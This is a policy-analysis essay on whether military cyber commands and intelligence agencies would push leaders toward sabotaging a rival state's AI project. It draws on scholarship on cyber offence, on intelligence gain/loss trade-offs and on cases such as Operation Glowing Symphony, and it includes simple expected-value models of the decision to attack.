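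In Israel, Unit 8200 of the military intelligence directorate intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations, so one military unit has both the access and much of the skill to use it. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, recruits agents and conducts sabotage abroad under the prime minister, and the air force would plan a strike. Israeli agencies have worked against Iran's nuclear programme, which gives them more experience than most of acting against another state's strategic programme, and they reportedly helped to create Stuxnet. No public evidence suggests that they are preparing to act against an AI project, and Israel's main adversaries are not leaders in AI.

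Israel's Unit 8200 trains young conscripts, many of whom go on to found or join technology companies. It relies on commercial suppliers for computing power. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 kept vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service against the armed forces of a friendly state.

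## The view that these agencies would press for early action

The argument that cyber commands would press for early action, as Europe's general staffs did in 1914, starts from what officers learn over a career. They see that people who fight get promoted, and they learn from doctrine that whoever waits in cyberspace loses ground. In a crisis over AI, the same officers or their close colleagues would be telling the president how far the rival had got. They could push the president towards an early attack without lying, just by reading thin evidence in the light of their training.

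This case combines writing about cyber forces in general with writing about AI. The work on cyber forces comes from Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University; Charles Smythe, a critic of American cyber strategy; and the officers who shaped that strategy. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who writes about AI, argues that rivals can see little of each other's progress, but he does not accuse intelligence agencies of exaggerating a rival's progress. Anyone who concludes that a cyber command would press for an attack on an AI project is applying Slayton's and Smythe's work to a new kind of target and adding a motive that Arnold does not mention.

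### How hackers won the status of fighters

In the early 1990s the American armed services treated computing as support work, which ranked below combat. In 1997 an Army task force found that promotion boards tended to favor command-track officers over technical specialists. Specialists who wanted rank and money therefore had good reason to present their work as a form of combat.

The Air Force went furthest. In 1994 a small office under Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot, planned to tie up Haiti's telephone lines during an American invasion. Haiti's air defences communicated over those lines, so blocking them could have let American aircraft arrive undetected. Haiti's military rulers agreed to step down, so the Air Force never used the plan. But it impressed Major General Kenneth Minihan, then head of the Air Force's intelligence agency, who began to lobby for a squadron of hackers with the legal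 status of a fighting unit. The Air Force ordered the creation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron in August 1995.

Rhoads recalled that the squadron spent most of its mission time on offence, although its official history emphasises defence. Members had to serve as defenders before they could join the attackers. In a 1998 exercise, the squadron's attackers overwhelmed its defenders and obtained the orders for air operations before headquarters had issued them. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, watched the exercise and warned that a military culture that prizes attack might fail to see that defence was more important and harder. The squadron's preference made sense for a new unit, because a successful attack is easier to show to a visiting general than a successful defence.

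Minihan became director of the NSA in 1996 and had a computer attack added to the Joint Staff's exercise the following year. About 25 NSA hackers broke into the systems of several headquarters, including Pacific Command, so quickly that the exercise ended after four days instead of the planned two weeks. The Pentagon then set up a joint task force to defend its networks. Its planners gave 10 of the 19 posts to operations officers because they thought commanders would listen to pilots and combat soldiers. They left most of the routine work, such as software updates and training, to other offices.

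After the Pentagon created Cyber Command, two Army organisations competed to run the Army's contribution. Both knew the role would bring money and a third star for the general in charge. The Army passed over the organisation that maintained its networks, partly because it paid too little attention to the enemy.

Disabling a rival AI project would be the most important operation a cyber force had ever carried out, and it would settle any remaining doubt about whether hackers are fighters. An ambitious officer therefore has a reason to keep such an option ready and to describe it favourably. But the same history weakens the claim that officers would want to use it. Specialists also gained status by detecting and expelling intruders, so the services rewarded confronting an enemy even when that didn't involve attacking one. Two of the biggest gains in status came from a plan that nobody carried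 out and an exercise against American headquarters. A real attack on a Chinese laboratory could fail in full view of the president, and the command could lose some of the standing it had won.

Congress also pays for preparation. A July 2025 law provided $1 billion over four years for offensive cyber operations, most of it for Indo-Pacific Command, and cut about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence, according to IBTimes UK's *'Hack Back:' New US Cyber Strategy Tells Private Firms to Respond Aggressively*. In his 2026 statement to Congress, published by U.S. Cyber Command, General Rudd said the command's work depends on powers like those of a military service, including more control over its own budget. Those powers give Cyber Command more of an army's institutional interests, but they do not tie its funding to launching a major attack.

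### Persistent engagement

For its first eight years, U.S. Cyber Command kept much of its force in reserve for wars and major attacks on the United States. In 2018, the command's *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority* warned that the country risked losing its lead and called instead for continuous operations to shape how adversaries behave. Officials call this approach "persistent engagement," which means contesting hostile hackers all the time rather than responding to separate incidents, as the command once did. They also use the phrase "defend forward," which means working inside foreign networks, as close as possible to the source of an attack, to stop it before it reaches American systems.

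General Paul Nakasone, who then led both Cyber Command and the NSA, told a military audience in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations* (2019) that Cyber Command would justify its existence by operating against adversaries continuously. He began with a question that the political scientist Samuel Huntington put to the Navy in 1954, when it had no enemy fleet left to fight and needed a new purpose: what did it do that obliged society to keep it? Foreign hackers had stolen secrets and interfered in elections in steps too small to provoke an armed response, and Nakasone argued that those steps were adding up to a shift in power. He wrote that the United States had kept its forces in reserve "past the point of decision", and that effects in cyberspace come from using capabilities, while merely possessing them achieves little.

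Supporters of the 1914 comparison could cite this case as evidence. A commander asked to justify his organisation answered with a doctrine that favours taking the initiative and requires a larger force, much as the 1984 theories of military offence would predict. Officers who have been told for years that waiting loses small contests may well assume that it would also lose the decisive one.

The doctrine has also lasted through the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration, according to Erica Lonergan in *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a collection from the British defence think tank RUSI. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 makes offensive operations a routine tool of government, according to The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon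 as next week, sources say*, reports that officials in early September previewed a Pentagon strategy that also stressed offence and AI. The White House has authorised private cyber firms to strike foreign targets, a step that Tucker (2026), in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*, compares with privateering.

The pace of operations is high. Rudd told Congress that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command also defends networks, so not all of these missions were attacks.

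Some officers want decisions made further down the chain of command. *The Things that Bedevil U.S. Cyber Power* (Edwards, 2025) describes Marine teams in the Pacific that found intruders in American networks and wanted to hit back. They had to report through several headquarters to Cyber Command, which was more cautious and told them to hold, and the intruders had often gone by the time the reporting was finished. Edwards, a Marine cyber officer, wants the Pentagon to let field commanders order limited cyber attacks much as they order artillery fire. This would go beyond a 2018 presidential memorandum that moved some approvals from the White House to the Pentagon. But he would keep strategic operations, and access to important networks, under strict oversight. An operation against China's leading AI laboratory would be strategic, so his proposal would not change who decides on it.

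Persistent engagement is a weaker guide to how officers would act in a crisis than it looks. Nakasone designed it for competition below the level of armed conflict, and a commander can approve thousands of small operations because none of them is likely to start a war. An attack on a project that a nuclear-armed rival considers vital to its future carries a very different risk, and the doctrine does not commit an officer to taking it.

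The doctrine may favour a different kind of early action. Nakasone said the command had moved away from holding targets "at risk" for a moment of its own choosing, partly because the computers it targets change constantly. A sabotage plan held in reserve until the rival nears superintelligence is the kind he was moving away from. His reasoning would support small, repeated interference with an AI project, beginning years before any crisis. No leader would then face a single choice like the Kaiser's on 1 August, and the rival might have trouble telling harassment from the start of a larger attack.

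Jason Healey, who had worked in Air Force intelligence and on cyber policy at the White House, raised a related worry in 2018 in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*. He agreed with the command's description of cyber conflict but thought its new approach ignored many of the risks, especially those of operating in the networks of other countries, including friendly ones.

### The cult of the cyber offensive

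Critics have applied the language of 1914 to cyber strategy. In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe argues that American leaders wrongly believe that attack has the advantage in cyberspace. Smythe, a former Marine, wrote the article as a graduate student at Georgetown University. He distinguishes espionage, which steals or manipulates information, from disruption, which temporarily blocks access to a system, and degradation, which does lasting damage. Espionage and disruption are often cheap, but degradation is slow and costly. He thinks leaders expect degradation to be easy because they lump all three together.

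Smythe notes that only 40 of 272 recorded cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 did significant damage. He also accuses officials of inflating the threat. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that might include a failure of the power grid. Smythe points out that the 2003 blackout in North America affected nearly 50 million Americans but that power returned within two days.

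Slayton's analysis in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* is more careful. She compares what an operation is worth to each side with what it costs each side, and concludes that no single offense-defense balance holds for all of cyberspace. The balance depends on the attackers' aims and on how well each organisation manages complicated systems. Intruders benefit because a large network has more flaws than its defenders can find, but defenders have full access to their own machines and can update and monitor them. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a shorter version for policymakers, Slayton attributes most successful attacks to the attackers' simple aims and the defenders' poor management.

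Attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to damage machinery. Stuxnet's makers had to learn how Iran's centrifuges behaved, and engineers often keep such knowledge in their heads, where hackers cannot copy it. Slayton estimates that the operation cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Smythe puts the delay at one to two years. Both considered Stuxnet overrated and wrote years after the attack, when the damage could be studied, yet their estimates of the delay differ severalfold. An agency forecasting how long an operation would delay an AI laboratory would have far less evidence.

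Neither Slayton nor Smythe discusses AI projects, but Slayton's method can be applied to them. Stealing documents from an AI laboratory is an attack on information and may be fairly easy, but delaying the laboratory for a year means overcoming backups, spare computers and the knowledge of its staff. Her method also explains why a state might try anyway, since an operation that is unlikely to succeed can look worthwhile if enough is at stake. She notes that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent on the fight over it, and a government that expected a decisive AI system would see even higher stakes.

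Scholars also disagree about whether AI is shifting the balance between attack and defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus, though scholars lean towards the view that attack has the advantage. *Deception and Detection* argues that automation will help defenders more because good attacks depend on creative deceit. Both papers consider AI as a tool for hackers rather than as their target.

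Smythe's evidence for a "cult" is thinner than his evidence that damage is hard to do. He relies largely on the wording of the 2018 vision, in which he sees a casual acceptance of preemptive action. He also concedes that the causes differ from those of 1914. Snyder blamed poor relations between soldiers and civilians for the old cult, while Smythe blames exaggerated threats and muddled categories. A president could correct muddled thinking with better analysis, but that analysis would meet resistance if officers held the belief because it served their organisation. Smythe does not show that they hold it for that reason.

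### Judging the threat and holding the means

Before 1914 the German General Staff both measured the growth of Russia's army and wrote the plan for fighting it. American agencies would be in a similar position with a rival AI project. The NSA would intercept the project's communications, and its director also commands the force that would attack the project's networks. The CIA would recruit agents inside the project and might propose the covert action against it. This is the assessor problem, in which the agencies that tell a leader how far the rival has progressed also hold the means to act on their assessment.

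The overlap would matter less if others could see the rival's progress for themselves. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, explains why they could not. Hendrycks and colleagues predict a standoff that requires each state to know roughly how far the other has come, and they suggest watching chips, data centres and computing power. Arnold replies that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter just as much, and are harder to see from outside than chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

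Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow and may be spread over many laboratories and sites. He thinks Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although many Chinese firms publish their models, which outsiders can examine. China might also spread false information to make its projects look less advanced, and analysts who expect such deception would no longer be reassured by signs of slow progress.

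A state could overestimate or underestimate the threat from a rival. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or American spies might miss a new model design until it was too late to respond. Arnold fears that a state with unclear evidence will judge an attack to be less harmful than permanent domination by its rival. Each side may also expect the other to reason this way and so try to strike first.

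Arnold gives no figures, but simple arithmetic shows how much would depend on the agencies. Let *A* be the harm from an attack, including retaliation, and *L* the harm from losing the race. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is about to win, and *s* the probability that an attack would stop it. An attack then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*s* × *L*). If losing the race would do 20 times as much harm as an attack, the threshold is 5 percent when the attack is certain to work and 10 percent when it has an even chance of working.

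At those stakes, an analyst could change the decision by estimating 12 percent instead of 8, and nobody could distinguish between the two estimates using the kind of evidence Arnold describes. The agencies would supply *p* and *s*, along with much of what the leader knew about *A*. The calculation also includes only two options, attacking now or never. A leader who could wait a month and learn more should want a higher probability before attacking, but the agencies would also have to judge whether there was a month to spare.

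Outsiders could check only parts of a warning. Company engineers could judge whether a reported breakthrough was plausible, but not whether the intercepted message describing it was genuine. The agency might even refuse to show them the message, to protect its source. Independent analysts can count data centres, but a warning about a secret algorithm would rest on evidence they cannot see. A president could ask a second intelligence agency to check the warning, but that agency might have no source in the same laboratory.

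None of this shows that the agencies would lean towards alarm. In DeepSeek's case, Arnold quotes the criticism that the intelligence agencies appeared to have given no warning, which is evidence of too little alarm. A service that officials have blamed for missing one breakthrough may be quicker to report the next, so the incident could raise later estimates of a rival's progress, but this is a guess.

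An agency can warn of a threat without recommending an attack. Minihan used the 1997 exercise to warn that American networks were open to intruders, which led to a new organisation. An agency that reports rapid Chinese progress can likewise ask for more analysts and spies, and ask again the following year. Cyber Command has particular reason to ask for people first, because it has struggled to raise enough forces for its existing missions, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. An attack would also test an agency's estimate and might end the threat that justified its new budget. An agency's officers have a stronger reason to press for action if they believe they are about to lose their access, because they would then be unable to act at all if they waited.

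## The view that intelligence habits make them cautious

The NSA, GCHQ and Unit 8200 all began as eavesdropping agencies, and Cyber Command developed alongside the NSA. An agency inside a rival's network keeps collecting intelligence while it leaves the network alone, and loses that source if it breaks the computers. Its officers therefore have a reason to advise against an attack. Moltke's officers had no such reason in 1914, because an army gained nothing by waiting in its barracks. This difference is the best argument against comparing these agencies with the general staffs.

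Career incentives also encourage caution. A president values a signals intelligence agency, which intercepts communications, for its reports. An officer who lost a source inside China's best AI laboratory by using it in a failed attack would soon have to explain why the reports had stopped.

### Intelligence gain/loss

Suppose an agency has been reading the internal mail of a rival's leading AI laboratory for a year. The mail shows which models the laboratory is training, how well they perform and what worries its managers. If the head of government then asks the agency to use the same access to disrupt the work, officials must make an intelligence gain/loss decision.

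Officials first estimate how long the disruption would delay the laboratory and how likely it is to work. They then consider what would be lost. The laboratory would investigate, and would probably find the way in and close it. Its investigators might recognise the same methods elsewhere, so the agency could also lose sources in other laboratories and ministries. An ally that relied on the laboratory's mail would lose it too. Officials also have to ask how long the source would have lasted anyway, because access is worth little if the laboratory will soon end it by replacing its equipment. Without the mail, the agency would also find it hard to tell whether the attack had worked.

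Attacking makes sense only when the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss of intelligence. The expected benefit is *s* × *B*, where *s* is the probability that the disruption succeeds and *B* is the benefit if it does. The expected loss is *q* × (*v* × *n* + *X*), where *q* is the probability that the attack exposes the agency's access, *v* is the value of one month's reports from the source, *n* is the number of months the source would otherwise last, and *X* is the value of the other sources at risk.

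If a disruption is worth 60 units and has an even chance of success, its expected benefit is 30. Suppose it also has a 90 percent chance of exposing the agency's access, which would end reports worth 2 units a month for the next year and lose other sources worth 20. The expected loss is then 0.9 × (24 + 20), or about 40, which exceeds the benefit, so the agency should keep reading. If the source has only a month left, the expected loss falls to about 20 and the agency should go ahead with the disruption.

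No official has real figures for these quantities, and the agency that owns the source supplies most of the estimates. An agency eager to keep its source could exaggerate the source's value, just as one eager to attack could exaggerate the threat.

Press accounts in 2010 described such a dispute over an internet forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch extremists. In 2008 American commanders concluded that fighters were using the forum to plan attacks on troops in Iraq, and they wanted it shut down. The CIA objected that it would lose a valuable source, but military hackers dismantled the forum, and the extremists moved to other sites. The CIA was reluctant, as the theory predicts, but its objection failed because the commanders believed their soldiers were dying.

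The Obama administration made this kind of weighing official policy in a secret directive of October 2012. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, two scholars of cyber conflict, describe the directive in a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It required officials to consider whether an offensive operation might compromise espionage or other cyber operations, and whether conventional means would suit the target better. It was also meant to keep the effects nonlethal and limited.

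### What cyber commanders said in public

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, examined the caution of American cyber officers in *Emerging Technology and the Cult of the Offensive* (Contemporary Security Policy, July 2024). She notes that scholars generally expect armed forces to believe in the offensive, yet many of the officers who led America's first cyber forces publicly expressed doubts about cyber attack.

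Lonergan studied statements by senior military leaders about when and how the armed forces should use cyber force. Her material includes speeches, interviews and testimony to Congress, from Keith Alexander, Cyber Command's first chief, in 2010 to Paul Nakasone in 2023. She uses the American case to develop a theory that would have to be tested on other cases.

She finds restraint and scepticism in the early years and traces them to two communities that shaped the new organisations, signals intelligence and the strategic nuclear community. The nuclear influence is understandable, since Cyber Command began under Strategic Command, the American nuclear headquarters, whose officers spend their careers maintaining weapons that they hope nobody will use.

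Which of these influences is stronger matters for a rival AI project, because an eavesdropper's caution depends on having a source to protect, while a nuclear officer's comes from fear of what the enemy will do next. That fear would grow if the target were vital to a nuclear-armed state. But the nuclear influence has probably faded more, since Cyber Command left Strategic Command's control when it became a full combatant command in 2018, while its ties to the NSA continue through the dual hat.

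Public speech is an imperfect guide to private advice. Officers who testify to Congress know that allies and adversaries are listening, and in the Obama years they were also defending a restrictive policy. The study covers one country, so it doesn't show how Chinese officers think. Lonergan also finds that the two communities kept shaping what leaders said after the cyber forces had gained autonomy and adopted more offensive strategies. She takes this as a sign of how strong the influence was. It also means that officers still used some of the language of restraint while their organisations attacked more, so their words are a weaker guide to what they would recommend in a crisis.

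Official strategy has since moved both towards and away from caution. *Welcome to Cyber Realism* (Brooking and Lonergan, 2023) traces the Pentagon's shift from deterrence in 2015 to "defend forward" in 2018 and then to a more modest strategy in 2023. The national strategy of March 2026 moved back towards offence. Strategy would not have changed so much from one administration to the next if inherited habits determined it.

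Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, call the culture of intelligence "more watchful and wary" than that of Delta Force, the Army's elite commando unit. They point out that Cyber Command's earlier chiefs came from signals intelligence, whereas its present head, General Rudd, comes from special operations. They think this makes a drive for dominance in cyberspace more likely. One appointment can't remake an organisation of thousands, but it also changed the leadership of the NSA, because the same officer leads both under the "dual hat" arrangement.

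### The Army's cyber branch

Jack Snyder, who co-wrote that article, also wrote one of the founding studies of the outbreak of war in 1914, which traced French belief in the offensive to officers' fears for their institution. In *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, Lonergan and Snyder (2025) examine why the US Army created a separate cyber branch in 2014. An Army branch is a career path with its own schools and identity, like the infantry or the artillery. The Army could have put its hackers in military intelligence or in the signal corps, which runs communications, and no other service set up an entirely new body for its own.

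Lonergan and Snyder interviewed officers and officials who had taken part and read their writings from the time. They credit a small group of "culture entrepreneurs", mostly mid-ranking officers from the edges of existing branches, who began arguing for a cyber branch as early as 2009. A few senior generals let them pursue the idea. The group wanted the Army to regard hackers as fighters and to adopt some of the culture of civilian hackers, who admire technical skill, experiment freely and dislike hierarchy.

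The Army's first generation of cyber officers learned their trade from an intelligence agency, because the Army relied on the NSA's schools and certificates while it developed its own courses. An Army civilian told two scholars that the priority at the NSA was "secrecy and intelligence collection and taking minimal risk". This is good evidence that intelligence habits spread into the military cyber forces.

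But the reformers were trying to escape those habits. One of them, the retired colonel Andrew Hall, recalled that the aim was to make cyber more like the Army "and less like military intelligence". They rejected the name "Cyber Corps" because it sounded like a support branch. They designed a badge of crossed lightning bolts to match the infantry's crossed rifles and the artillery's crossed cannons. The branch's number, 17, put it between aviation and special forces. The Army agreed to all of this and classed cyber as a combat arm.

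The reformers had much less success with careers. The Army still promotes generalists, and it moves good technical officers into command if they want to rise. Lonergan and Snyder say this has created a "split personality", with a cyber culture that fits badly with the rest of the Army. They worry that cyber officers may fail to explain their options to other commanders, who could then overestimate or underestimate what an operation would achieve. They also describe a form of gain/loss that involves tools rather than sources, in which an operator may have to decide whether one attack is worth using up a tool that took a long time to develop and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

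Lonergan and Snyder separate military culture, which concerns how soldiers see themselves, from strategic culture, which concerns when they think a state should use force. They allow that a "warrior ethos" may tilt officers towards offensive strategies, but they do not test this, and they do not claim that cyber officers either favour attack or avoid it. An officer who insists on being seen as a fighter can still advise a president not to attack a laboratory.

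### Operation Glowing Symphony

Operation Glowing Symphony, which Cyber Command launched in late 2016 against the Islamic State's media network, is the best-documented case of agencies disagreeing over a cyber attack. The idea came from Joint Task Force Ares, the unit Cyber Command set up to fight the group online. WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* describes how a task force member named Neil drew the media network for his leaders as a bicycle wheel, with everything connected to one central point, and saw them begin to nod. The unit spent the spring and summer of 2016 preparing. The commander of Cyber Command controlled the unit, although Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was running the war. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES Operation Glowing Symphony* (2018) takes this as a sign that the unit could act against the group anywhere in the world.

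The Islamic State kept its material on servers in some 35 countries, and Cyber Command proposed to attack them without telling the governments concerned. The FBI and the CIA objected, and the National Security Council held the operation back, according to The Defense Post. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* sets out who stood where:

| Position | Officials |
|---|---|
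| Acting without notice would damage relations, especially with allies | John Brennan (CIA), John Kerry (State Department), James Comey (FBI), James Clapper (director of national intelligence) |
| Giving notice risked leaks that would ruin the operation | Ash Carter (defense secretary), Joseph Dunford (chairman of the Joint Chiefs), Michael Rogers (NSA and Cyber Command) |

The administration eventually notified 15 countries, and the operation went ahead. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (2020), a press report on declassified files, adds that at least one agency lodged a formal "non-concur", which sent the dispute up to senior leaders. They resolved it, but Cyber Command could not carry out the operation as first planned. Cyber Command's briefers complained that vetting targets was "lengthy and difficult", according to CyberScoop.

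Cyber Command asked the FBI and GCHQ for help, Cox reported for Vice. *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes close coordination with the FBI as a key to the operation. The command judged that it had delayed and degraded the Islamic State's propaganda by using up the group's time and resources, according to The Washington Post. Private researchers doubted how much of the decline was due to the hacking, since the group was also losing on the battlefield.

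Most of the recorded objections concerned allies and police cooperation, and intelligence sources rarely come up. The clearest evidence that the agencies were protecting sources comes from Carter. War on the Rocks quotes his complaint that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent its use", saying it would hinder collection. He said he would have understood this if they had been supplying a steady stream of useful intelligence. Carter had lost some of these arguments and may have been unfair to his opponents. But a defense secretary had little reason to invent the complaint, and it fits the behaviour expected from gain/loss reasoning.

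Rogers's position fits the theory less well. He led the NSA, the country's largest eavesdropping agency, yet he sided with those who wanted to strike without warning. He may have had little to lose, because Cyber Command could probably find the group's media again. But his example shows that an officer who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command will not always put intelligence collection first, and that the restraint in this case came largely from other agencies.

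### Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011

American governments have also turned down cyber attacks and then used other kinds of force. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies planned to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple his government's finances. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the planners were confident they could do it. Bush administration officials rejected the plan because they feared the damage would spread through the banking system to the rest of the Middle East, Europe and perhaps the United States.

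In March 2011 the Obama administration considered opening the air campaign in Libya with a cyber attack on Muammar Gaddafi's air defences. According to the New York Times, some administration officials and military officers opposed the idea because they feared setting a precedent for Russia and China, and doubted that the military could prepare the attack in time. They also could not settle whether the president could order it without informing Congress. The United States used aircraft and missiles instead.

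Supporters of the caution view often cite both cases, which show that planners don't always get their way. Officers were among those who doubted the Libyan plan. But the reported objections were about damage spreading, precedent, law and time, and none was about protecting a source. Intelligence agencies even helped to prepare the Iraqi plan. Refusing the cyber attack didn't keep the peace in either case, because the United States bombed both countries within days or weeks. A government that rejected a cyber operation against an AI project might likewise choose a missile strike.

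The Iraqi objection still applies fairly well to AI, because a large data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as an AI developer, and officials would worry about harming those other users. The Libyan worry about time applies even better, since getting access to a well-guarded laboratory could take far longer than a crisis would last.

### Operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016

Valeriano and Jensen offer evidence of restraint on a larger scale, using the same dataset of 272 operations that Smythe used to count damaging attacks. They attribute the rarity of such attacks partly to gain/loss, since damaging a network can ruin spying that depends on staying inside it for years.

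Rivals also seldom retaliate severely. Only 89 of the 272 operations, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Of the other 35, the Cato Institute paper attributes 25 to American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. The Americans had usually waited inside the adversary's networks and gathered intelligence before striking at a specific threat. Only 11 of the 272 operations, or 4 percent, seem to have won even a temporary political concession, and all 11 also involved diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

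These figures are consistent with spies being patient, but also with other explanations. Slayton and Smythe both think lasting damage is hard to inflict, so states may have attacked less because they were less able to. Healey and Snyder argue that calm in cyberspace may reflect the general absence of direct war between great powers. If so, the calm would not survive a crisis grave enough to make a government consider sabotaging a rival's AI. They compare cyber rivalry with the great-power crises of 1905 to 1914, in which both sides kept within limits until they stopped caring about those limits.

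The data also have gaps. Good spying goes unnoticed, so the true share of espionage is probably higher than recorded. But successful covert sabotage can look like an ordinary breakdown, so it would go unrecorded too. The compilers later extended the dataset to 2020, which still covers little of the period since Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement. Valeriano and Jensen feared in 2019 that the new approach would favour "the soldier over the spy" and make escalation more likely. They defended the older restraint as a policy and didn't expect habit to preserve it.

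### When the target is worth more than the source

An agency will hold back to protect a source only while the source is worth more than disrupting the target. Most cyber targets are worth little enough that an agency listening in on them can usually argue for waiting. A laboratory about to build a decisive AI system would be worth far more than any source inside it. Suppose the benefit of disrupting it in the earlier example rises tenfold, from 60 units to 600. Even if the chance of success is only 50%, the expected gain is 300 units, against an expected loss of about 40.

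Defenders of the caution view reasonably reply that the source also becomes more valuable. As the rival advances, its mail may be the only reliable evidence of how close it is, and a president who attacked would then have to guess. If the reports became about 13 times as valuable, the loss from attacking would again roughly match the gain, and the agency would keep reading the mail.

That answer holds only while the agency can expect more useful reports. If the rival will finish in two months, and the reports are useful only for stopping it, the agency can lose at most two months of reports. On the same figures, the loss drops to about 65, far below the gain of 300. An agency that had argued for patience for years might therefore call for action near the end, when the president had least time to question the advice. Its change of mind could be more persuasive than the advice of the general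 staffs of 1914, which had favoured the offensive all along, because everyone would know what the famously cautious agency was giving up.

The agency might also look for a plan that spares its own source. If another service could bomb the data centre, or get in a different way, the agency might be able to keep reading the mail. A gain/loss assessment would then favour a missile over the quiet cyber operation, though the missile is more dangerous. Fear of retaliation is a better safeguard here, because officers would fear the response to a missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival whether or not they had a source to lose.

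How much an agency's caution matters also depends on whether leaders listen to it, and scholars disagree about that. *Principals with Agency* (2022) covers cyber operations from Ronald Reagan's presidency to Barack Obama's. Civilian leaders had credible experts outside the military to consult, yet they eventually adopted the military's preferences, even where the president had first wanted the opposite. In a later article for the Journal of Strategic Studies, listed by the Saltzman Institute, Lonergan instead asks why civilian leaders follow officers' wishes less on cyber strategy than on other kinds of warfare. If she is right, a president could overrule an agency's caution about stopping a rival AI project as easily as its eagerness.

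## The view that the pressure would come from political leaders

If a president can overrule the agencies, a decision to attack a rival AI project may depend mostly on what the president believes about AI. A president could demand an attack that no general has proposed, out of a belief that the first country to build a decisive system will dominate the world for good. But a president who sees AI as an important industry in which second place is tolerable could refuse an attack even if every agency recommends it. Trachtenberg similarly argues that the civilians who chose general mobilisation in 1914 knew it meant war.

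On this view, the agencies still supply evidence and carry out orders, but the pressure to act starts with politicians and the people they listen to, including AI executives and generals.

### Beliefs about AI as a cause of attack

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that the pressure for an attack would come from political leaders. Mueller is a political scientist at RAND, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. He writes that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and they then decided that an attack was a good idea, given what they believed about its risks. He thinks leaders' expectations of AI matter more than what it can really do and how soon. A president might therefore order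 an attack to stop a weapon that the rival could never have built.

Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner, including military and cyber weapons that nobody could defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A leader who expected even the first two would see a rival's project as a threat to the state's survival. Mueller himself expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and thinks armies and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. A leader who shared that timetable would have little reason to hurry.

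He also warns against assuming that Chinese leaders want to attack American AI. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the research and put it to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy what their spies were trying to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company built.

Experts disagree so much about AGI that leaders could believe very different things about it. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AGI could do this to a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off networks. He argues that even a state with a vastly better arms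 industry could not take over North Korea, or do much to coerce it. He concludes that the United States has less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first.

A president's choice between these views could matter more than how any analyst slants the evidence. The agencies would supply most of the estimates in the earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile. But the estimate of *L*, the harm from losing the race, rests largely on a belief about what AI can do for its owner, and presidents can form that belief without secret intelligence.

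If losing would be 20 times as harmful as an attack with an even chance of working, the threshold for attacking is a 10 percent probability that the rival is about to win. If a leader thinks losing would be 200 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A leader who agrees with Fearon might think losing would be only twice as harmful, and should then hold off even when certain that the rival is about to win. An analyst who raises the estimated probability from 8 to 12 percent has much less influence on the decision than the leader's view of how harmful losing would be.

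American politicians already talk about the size of the lead. In July 2026 Representative Michael McCaul, whose committee had received extensive briefings on Anthropic's model Mythos, said that "we know China is three to five months behind us" and that this was not very long, according to Defense One (2026). McCaul was worried about what Mythos could do in the wrong hands, and he did not propose an attack. But he described the gap as known, and on Arnold's account it is very hard to measure because rivals can see little of each other's progress.

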